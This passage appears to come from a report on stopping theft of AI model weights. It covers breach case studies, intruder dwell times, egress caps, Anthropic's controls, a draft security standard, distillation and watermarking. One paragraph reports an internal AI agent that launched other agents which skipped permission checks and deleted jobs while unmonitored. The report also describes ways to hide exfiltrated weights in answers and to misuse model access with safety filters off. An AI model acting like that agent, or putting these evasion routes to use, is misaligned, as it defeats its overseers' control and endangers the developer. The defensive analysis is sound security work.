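The largest claimed volume comes from the attack on the film studio Sony Pictures. The attackers claimed to have taken about 100 TB, but published far less. Employees found a threatening message on their screens on 24 November 2014, about two months after the attackers got in, according to press accounts. If both figures are right, the attackers sent out an average of 1.7 TB a day, more than the 1 TB of text a day in the estimate for OpenAI.

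Sony learned of the theft because the attackers announced themselves. Public sources don't show how closely the company was monitoring its outgoing traffic. A film studio routinely sends very large video files, so even a huge transfer might not have looked unusual.

In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 1 TB from the chip designer Nvidia, after roughly a week inside its network. Nvidia said it became aware of an incident on 23 February. It confirmed the theft of employee credentials and proprietary information, but not the volume, and it didn't describe how staff noticed or what outgoing traffic they were monitoring. The group's first release was about 20 GB, or 2% of what it claimed to have.

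Sending 1 TB in a week takes an average of 143 GB a day, or about 13 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can manage. The claim is therefore physically plausible, but it remains unproven, because a group demanding money for stolen files has a reason to exaggerate how many it has.

If the claim is true, a large technology company lost as much data in about a week as a 1 TB model contains. But if Lapsus$ took only what it first released, the case is weak evidence of how a company would notice the theft of a model.

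### Files an insider took from Google

Court records give a much firmer account of the case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to the first indictment, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023.

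According to the indictment, Google monitored and logged certain outgoing data transfers, including those to file-sharing services. But it did not notice a problem until Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. Six days later, Ding told a company investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement saying that all copies were gone.

After learning that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese startup, Google searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads around 29 December. This was 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last one in the original series.

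The evidence was in the logs all along, but nobody had recognised it. The first alarm revealed only a small part of the theft to Google. A developer who finds one suspicious transfer of weights should therefore check immediately what else the same person or machine has sent, since earlier transfers may contain most of the file.

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and a second one, which the Department of Justice announced in February 2025, covered more than 1,000. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At a generous 1 MB per page, 2,000 pages come to 2 GB, or 0.2% of a 1 TB model. Ding took the files over nearly a year. Uploading 1 TB in that time would require sending almost 3 GB a day, which is more than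 his estimated total.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that a judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding was working for the Chinese government. The judge found the evidence of theft sufficient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

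Secrets can also be stolen without a network connection. The authorities accuse a former OpenAI engineer of planting a recording device in a restricted conference room, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

### Model weights that escaped

In two well-known cases, actual model weights got out, and both times the source was somebody who had permission to hold a copy.

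Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA models in late February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights publicly. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 2 bytes each. Meta had sent the files to the researchers itself, so monitoring its outgoing traffic would have shown only approved downloads.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with about 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of one of the company's older models and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked copy was a reduced version with a watermark. At 2 bytes per parameter, the full model would take up about 140 GB. It is not publicly known how long the employee had the file before it appeared online.

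Both leaks came from copies that were already outside the companies' inference servers, so capping those servers' traffic would not have prevented either one. RAND's warning about less secure copies applies to both.

Between the Mistral leak and early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights. The White House has accused China of large-scale distillation, which copies a model's abilities through its answers and doesn't require the weights.

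The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody published the files, and a government or company that stole weights for its own use would have every reason to keep them private. If each theft had a 20% chance of becoming public, and there had been three, the chance that the public would have heard of none of them is:

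(1 − 0.2)³ ≈ 51%

Twenty such thefts would almost certainly have produced at least one public case. The lack of one is therefore stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a few successes, unless skilled thieves are much harder to discover than assumed in this example.

### Anthropic's intruders in 2026

On 26 October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. According to Yildirim, the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Cathedral carried out the test under an Anthropic programme that rewards outside researchers for finding weaknesses.

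Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. Neither company has published how much data was involved.

The companies also disagree about the test. Anthropic says the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Cathedral didn't disclose all of its activity. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that Cathedral's report is still a draft and that no one has independently confirmed either account.

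Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it", and that it cut off access the same day. If that is accurate, Anthropic discovered the activity much faster than Equifax or Google discovered the thefts of their data. But the statement doesn't show how much the monitoring missed, and researchers who plan to report their findings have less reason to hide than thieves do.

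The 12 hours cover the agents' search for sensitive information, not the time they would have needed to copy a large file. AI agents can search a network faster than people can, but a capped link limits both to the same transfer speed. As break-ins become quicker, transfer time may therefore make up a larger share of the time a defender has to respond.

In April 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating apparent unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. A contractor's employee seems to have helped the people who used it. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems. An egress cap doesn't prevent this kind of misuse.

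### How long intruders go unnoticed

Individual cases are few and often unusual, so statistics about many intrusions are a useful check. Security firms measure dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

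The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at the victim. Dwell times reached nearly 400 days in intrusions that used one family of malicious software. These longer figures are probably the better guide for weights, because the most capable attackers a developer has to plan for are states, which gain from staying hidden. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to reveal themselves, which ends the dwell time.

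Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. Another 34% learned of it from an outside party, according to a summary of *M-Trends 2026*. The remaining 14% presumably heard from the attackers, for example through a ransom demand. The median dwell time was 25 days for victims who learned from outsiders and nine days for those who found the intruder on their own.

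Outsiders can often discover a theft of customer records because the records turn up for sale or criminals use them. Stolen weights may never turn up, so a developer can expect less help from outsiders than the average victim of data theft gets, and has to rely more on its own monitoring.

The same summary gives a median dwell time of 146 days for 2015, about ten times the current figure. Mandiant attributes the latest rise to a group of intruders who stay hidden longer, often inside equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers.

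The device that enforces an egress cap is also at the edge of the network, so a developer who used an ordinary router would be relying on the kind of machine where spies have stayed hidden longest. The simple offline counters that Greenblatt proposed would give an intruder far less to exploit.

Long dwell times also affect how long a developer should keep its logs. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so they can't see how an intrusion of nearly 400 days began. Stealing a 1 TB model at 5 GB a day, the limit that Rinberg and colleagues reported for verification, would take 200 days. A developer with 90 days of logs would never have even half of the evidence at one time. Google could reconstruct Ding's uploads because its records went back 19 months, and Equifax could work out what had been taken because the thieves hadn't erased the logs. A service that sends 1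 TB of text a day would need 400 TB, before compression, to store 400 days of answers, which a company of that size can afford.

### Comparing discovery times with transfer times

Dividing the file size by a discovery time gives the outgoing rate at which a thief would finish just as somebody noticed:

break-even rate = file size ÷ time to discovery

The defender has to keep the thief below this rate. The table applies the formula to the discovery times above. The last column assumes a stolen copy one-tenth the size of the original.

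| Time to discovery | Days | Break-even rate for 1 TB | Break-even rate for 0.1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, by the thieves' account | 7 | 143 GB a day | 14 GB a day |
| Median intrusion (Kutscher) | 14 | 71 GB a day | 7 GB a day |
| Equifax (GAO) | 76 | 13 GB a day | 1.3 GB a day |
| Median espionage case (Kutscher) | 122 | 8 GB a day | 0.8 GB a day |
| Longest-hidden malware family (Kutscher) | about 400 | 2.5 GB a day | 0.25 GB a day |
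| Ding, from first upload (Department of Justice) | 587 | 1.7 GB a day | 0.17 GB a day |

A cap of 1 TB a day, the estimated normal traffic of a large text service, is too loose for every case in the table. If the developer compressed its answers and lowered the cap to 90 GB a day, a thief who used the full allowance would need 11 days to steal a 1 TB model. That is longer than the week Lapsus$ described but shorter than the median dwell time.

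Verification protects the weights better. At 5 GB a day, a thief would have about 610 GB of a 1 TB model after 122 days, the median time to discover espionage, so a defender who discovered the theft then could stop it before it was complete. If discovery took 400 days, the thief would have finished long before. Stealing a copy one-tenth the size would take only 20 days, which is longer than the overall median time to discovery but much shorter than the median for espionage.

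These comparisons are rough because an intruder usually spends part of the dwell time looking around, not copying data. At Equifax, unidentified people first got into the network on 10 March 2017 but took nothing, and GAO treats the theft that began in May as a separate incident. If the same people were responsible for both, the dwell time was 141 days, of which they spent 76 copying data. A weight thief would also need time to find the weights and prepare the transfer, so using the whole dwell time overstates how much the thief could steal.

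A theft can also continue after it is discovered. Equifax needed about a day to take its website offline, and its security staff saw more suspicious activity during that time.

More importantly, the intruders in these statistics didn't need to use much of a service's outgoing traffic. A thief who fills a 90 GB cap and displaces every customer's answers would be discovered far sooner than the median of 14 days, but one who hides data in answers that still satisfy customers may go undetected for longer.

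### What is missing from the record

Dwell-time statistics include only the intrusions that somebody discovers, so the median makes discovery look faster than it is across all intrusions. Suppose that 100 intruders break into company networks, and the companies eventually discover 60 of them, with a median dwell time of 14 days. The companies found half of those 60 within two weeks, which is only 30% of all the intruders.

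This also makes changes in the median hard to interpret. If investigators get better at finding intruders who have been hidden for a year, more long cases are counted and the median rises, even though security has improved. Kutscher thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers who are better at evading defences, but both could be happening at once. Mandiant's figures also come from the organisations it investigated, which may differ from AI developers in how well they defend themselves and who attacks them.

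Reported volumes can be too high or too low, because thieves like those who attacked Sony and Nvidia may exaggerate and victims may not know how much they lost. Equifax's investigation took two months, even with intact logs. Yildirim mentions a hacker who recently used AI agents to break into more than 100 business websites, and the extent of any theft remains unclear. An egress counter that the intruder couldn't reach would measure how many bytes left before discovery, but none of these cases provides such a measurement.

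No victim is known to have had a cap on outbound data sized to protect one large file. Equifax, Sony and Nvidia had ordinary corporate networks with many kinds of traffic. The same monitoring effort should be more effective on a server that only answers requests, though no recorded theft tests this.

Stolen weights also differ from most stolen data because they are worth little until the copy is nearly complete. A thief with a tenth of Equifax's records would have had the details of more than 14 million people, but a tenth of a model's weights would not be a working model. Discovering a theft halfway through came too late for many of Equifax's consumers, but it could still save most of a model's value.

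## Which limits are in use, and what do they leave open?

At least one AI developer now limits outgoing data to protect its weights, though none of the recorded thefts tested such a limit. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls as one of more than 100 security measures.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

The measures came with Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is the company's set of protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a thief with the weights could run the model on other hardware, without the company's monitoring and safeguards.

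Most of the measures follow established practice at other companies, but Anthropic called the egress limits more unusual and experimental. A cap slows all outgoing traffic, and security systems can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time "that exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems. It did not claim that the limits were already that low in 2025.

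To set the limits, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, and Anthropic reports that this helped them detect and respond to intrusions. The limits also help the company prepare to move the weights onto networks with no outside connection, which it thinks may eventually be necessary.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and described them as making the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". That is weaker than "very difficult", and the description doesn't indicate how close the limits had come to the earlier goal.

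A second risk report followed in August. It lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known gap.

None of these descriptions gives the limit in bytes per day, the exact size of the weights, or the result of a test that tried to copy a large file out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals, also has redactions, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. This is a better reason to keep an alarm threshold secret than a hard cap, because a thief who knows the threshold knows how much traffic will go unnoticed. A thief who knows that a cable carries at most 25 GB a day still needs 120 days to send 3 TB. A developer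 could publish only the minimum transfer time, or have an outside auditor confirm it.

Comparing such figures between companies would still be difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that AI developers and data-centre operators have no shared standard, so they have to treat their facilities like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls. NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on the problem. Its July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), examines threats and security gaps and gives basic recommendations.

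According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. If a 1 TB model leaked at 5 GB a day, 30 days of records would cover only 15% of it, which may be enough to notice the leak but not to measure it. Some customers have had agreements under which Anthropic keeps nothing. A verifier could still check the answers these customers receive, but only before deleting them.

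### Which attackers the limits are meant to stop

RAND defined five security levels in its 2024 report, according to the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers |
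| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND based the security levels on 38 distinct ways of attacking an AI developer. The levels differ greatly. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

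Anthropic uses its own levels, but its ASL-3 is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders with access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 does not exclude these insiders. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently stop the attackers ASL-3 excludes.

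The excluded states are also the attackers most likely to be patient enough to steal weights slowly and skilled enough to tamper with a well-guarded cap.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends security roughly at SL4 across the industry. Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for these models. It argues that if careful developers held back alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also plans "moonshot" projects to find ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. By April 2026 it had selected two and started work on them.

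Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. Its reasons, listed on ai.rud.is, include new data centres whose operators vary in how well they handle security, and AI models that improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used an AI workflow to automatically rebuild and redeploy its tools whenever security products detected them. Detecting one tool may not end a theft by such an intruder, but a cap would continue to slow it.

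### What the SL5 draft asks of a cap

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues adapts a US government catalogue of security controls. One of these, SC-7(10), requires an organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information and to test its defences regularly. The draft's hardware limit on outgoing data falls under this control and depends on the size of the model and the expected attackers. If a developer wanted any theft to take at least 400 days, it could allow 7.5 GB a day for a 3 TB model but only 2.5 GB a day for a 1 TB model. It would have to lower the cap whenever it switched to a smaller model, even if customers wanted just as much text. The draft doesn't set a minimum time for theft. It lists the bandwidth thresholds as an open question and leaves the frequency of tests to each organisation.

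The draft puts the cap around a "Weight Enclave", a small group of machines in one building that run only approved software. The enclave is part of a larger guarded network with no outside connections, so a thief who gets data past the cap still has to get it across a second boundary.

To stay within the limit, the developer can remove a model's reasoning from its answers or combine many results into one before sending them. The developer could also send out only the plan for an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out. Training one model across several sites is harder, because the copies have to exchange far more data than the limit allows. According to the draft, such training may be infeasible, and a speculative alternative is to move each day's updates between sites on encrypted disks.

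The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft, says current best practice falls short of SL5 and thinks AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches that level. It thanks the heads of security at several companies, including OpenAI, for contributing, but notes that this doesn't imply endorsement. The acknowledgment is therefore not evidence that OpenAI uses such a cap.

### Copies on other companies' machines

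A single cap can't cover all the places where Anthropic's models run. In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Offering the model through those services puts copies of its weights on other companies' hardware.

In late 2025 a critic argued that this arrangement probably broke Anthropic's own policy, which then promised a high level of protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". The critic said that the three cloud companies might have such teams, and that a team with an executive's backing could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights.

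The dispute was partly about the word "insider". The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. The critic took "insiders" to mean only Anthropic's own staff, so employees of a cloud company would count as outside attackers.

Anthropic's staff replied that ASL-3 protections apply in every cloud environment. One of them took "insiders" to include people at partner companies who are authorised to access the weights, so the policy's promise would not cover those people. The same person thought the promise did cover partner employees who can reach the machines but lack that authorisation, and had the impression, not based on an audit, that Anthropic was keeping it.

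The two sides also disagreed about whether someone with access to the hardware could extract the weights. A defender of the arrangement noted that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Thiergart and colleagues give this some support, noting that the security designs of current commercial AI chips don't cover physical attacks.

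The critic thought such a theft was unlikely because a company caught doing it would suffer enormously. The critic cared more about whether the policy's promises meant anything.

Anthropic's published documents don't establish whether its partners limit egress. Its 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent security and lists nine example controls, such as audit logs and protection against insiders. Egress limits are not among the nine, though partners may have them anyway. The February 2026 report's definition of sophisticated insiders still doesn't specify whether a cloud company's employees count. If Anthropic capped egress from its own servers at 25 GB a day but a partner's copy had no cap, a thief could take the weights from the partner as fast as its network allowed.

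### Exits that the counter doesn't see

A cap counts the bytes on particular network connections, so other controls have to keep the weights from leaving by another route.

Employees' computers are one such route, because some staff need the weights for their work. At Anthropic, anyone who requests access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software. Other controls stop anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside the protected area, where the cap would no longer apply.

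Backups need the same protection as the original. A stolen encrypted backup is useless without its key, but the key is small enough to pass any practical cap almost instantly. The encrypted disks that would be sent between buildings under the SL5 draft carry the same risk, since anyone who intercepted one would need only its key. The draft therefore requires AI chips in the enclave to hold the keys for their encrypted data in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read.

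Side channels, such as message timing, a computer's power use or its radio emissions, usually carry data slowly, so they threaten keys much more than weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose shielding the racks that hold the weights and banning wireless devices from the rooms, but they haven't settled how strong the shielding needs to be.

The draft calls for three protections against physical removal: entrances that admit one person at a time, two-person rules, and chips that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response. It also warns that someone who modified a chip during manufacture could bypass every other protection.

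Insiders can use any of these routes, and both the LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people who had permission to hold a copy. The draft sorts employees into five levels by how sensitive their access is, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for more sensitive access. It expresses doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state from recruiting one, and suggests that governments may have to help.

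AI agents that work inside a developer's network are insiders too. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started others that skipped permission checks, and no monitoring covered any of them. One of these agents deleted many other jobs. Staff found out only because of the damage, and an agent that copied a file would have caused no such damage. Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no records to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

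### Secrets too small for a cap

A 50-page description of a new training method takes up about 150 KB as plain text. Even a cap of 2.5 GB a day would let someone send it out in about five seconds.

Such a description may be worth nearly as much as the weights to a rival with its own computers. RAND (2026) has extended its work on weights to algorithmic secrets like these. The SL5 draft also lists them as assets to protect, but it relies on having no outside connections and on vetting staff, because a bandwidth limit wouldn't help.

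Private adapters for public models, at 10 to 200 MB, are nearly as exposed. Under the same cap, sending one out would take between six minutes and two hours. Stretching the theft of a 200 MB adapter to 400 days would require a cap of 0.5 MB a day, enough for only about 250 answers of 1,000 tokens each. An organisation with a valuable adapter is better off controlling who can reach the file and checking the answers that go out.

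### Using a model without taking it

An intruder may not need to copy the weights. Running a leading model takes expensive hardware, which the developer already has, so the intruder could use the model there instead. A plan for a cyberattack is only a few pages of text, and no practical cap on output would block it.

An outside tip revealed one incident of this kind. It was probably the one the press reported in April 2026, in which Mythos Preview was misused through a vendor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. Nobody took any weights, but the key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

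Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Unauthorised use does less lasting harm than theft because a developer can end it by cancelling a key, whereas someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Still, a few weeks of unauthorised use may be long enough for someone to carry out a specific plan.

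Closing one route also makes the others more appealing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as checks on customers get stricter and protection against copying through outputs improves. A tight egress cap would instead push attackers towards misusing the model on the servers where it already runs.

### Copying abilities through permitted answers

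Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on many of the first model's answers. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a warning that named six China-based firms in connection with distillation.

An egress cap can't prevent distillation, because distillation uses the answers the developer sells. It also requires little data. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and these clearly improve another model's performance at coding, hacking or biology. If each of 10,000 transcripts contained 20,000 tokens of output, the total would be 400 MB. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends that much in 35 seconds.

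Anthropic's main defences reduce how much other models can learn from each answer. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. When the model uses tools, a smaller model also shortens and paraphrases any passages of 50 to 500 tokens that it writes between steps. Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. In August 2026 the defences covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

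The same rewriting could also disturb stolen weights hidden in the original wording, but only in passages Anthropic rewrites, and only if the intruder doesn't control the machine that rewrites them.

Distillation is less complete than stealing the weights, since the copier may gain only some of the original's abilities. The copier also needs a model to start from and the computing power to train it. The developer can look for distillation in customer accounts, where large numbers of systematic questions may stand out, while a weight thief has to break into the servers first.

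### Tracing a stolen copy

If a theft succeeds, a forensic watermark like the one Brown and colleagues tested can help the developer find out where it happened. Before sending the weights to a server, the developer changes some of the numbers in a pattern unique to that copy. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers. If the file turns up later, the developer can use the pattern to identify the stolen copy.

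The pattern needs only 26 bits to give each of 10,000 servers a different label every day for ten years, about 36.5 million labels in all. A weight file has room for the developer to repeat the label many times, which makes it harder to erase by accident, though a thief might still remove it on purpose.

A watermark could have helped with a dispute like the one over Anthropic's cloud partners. If each company's copies carried a different watermark, the one in a leaked file would identify whose machines it came from. That might also deter insiders, who would know that investigators could trace a leak to a copy few people could reach.

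However, the developer needs the stolen file to read the label. The file is easy to get if a thief posts the weights online, but not if a government runs them in secret. If the thief offers the model only as an online service, investigators see only its answers, so they would need a different kind of mark that shows up in the model's behaviour.
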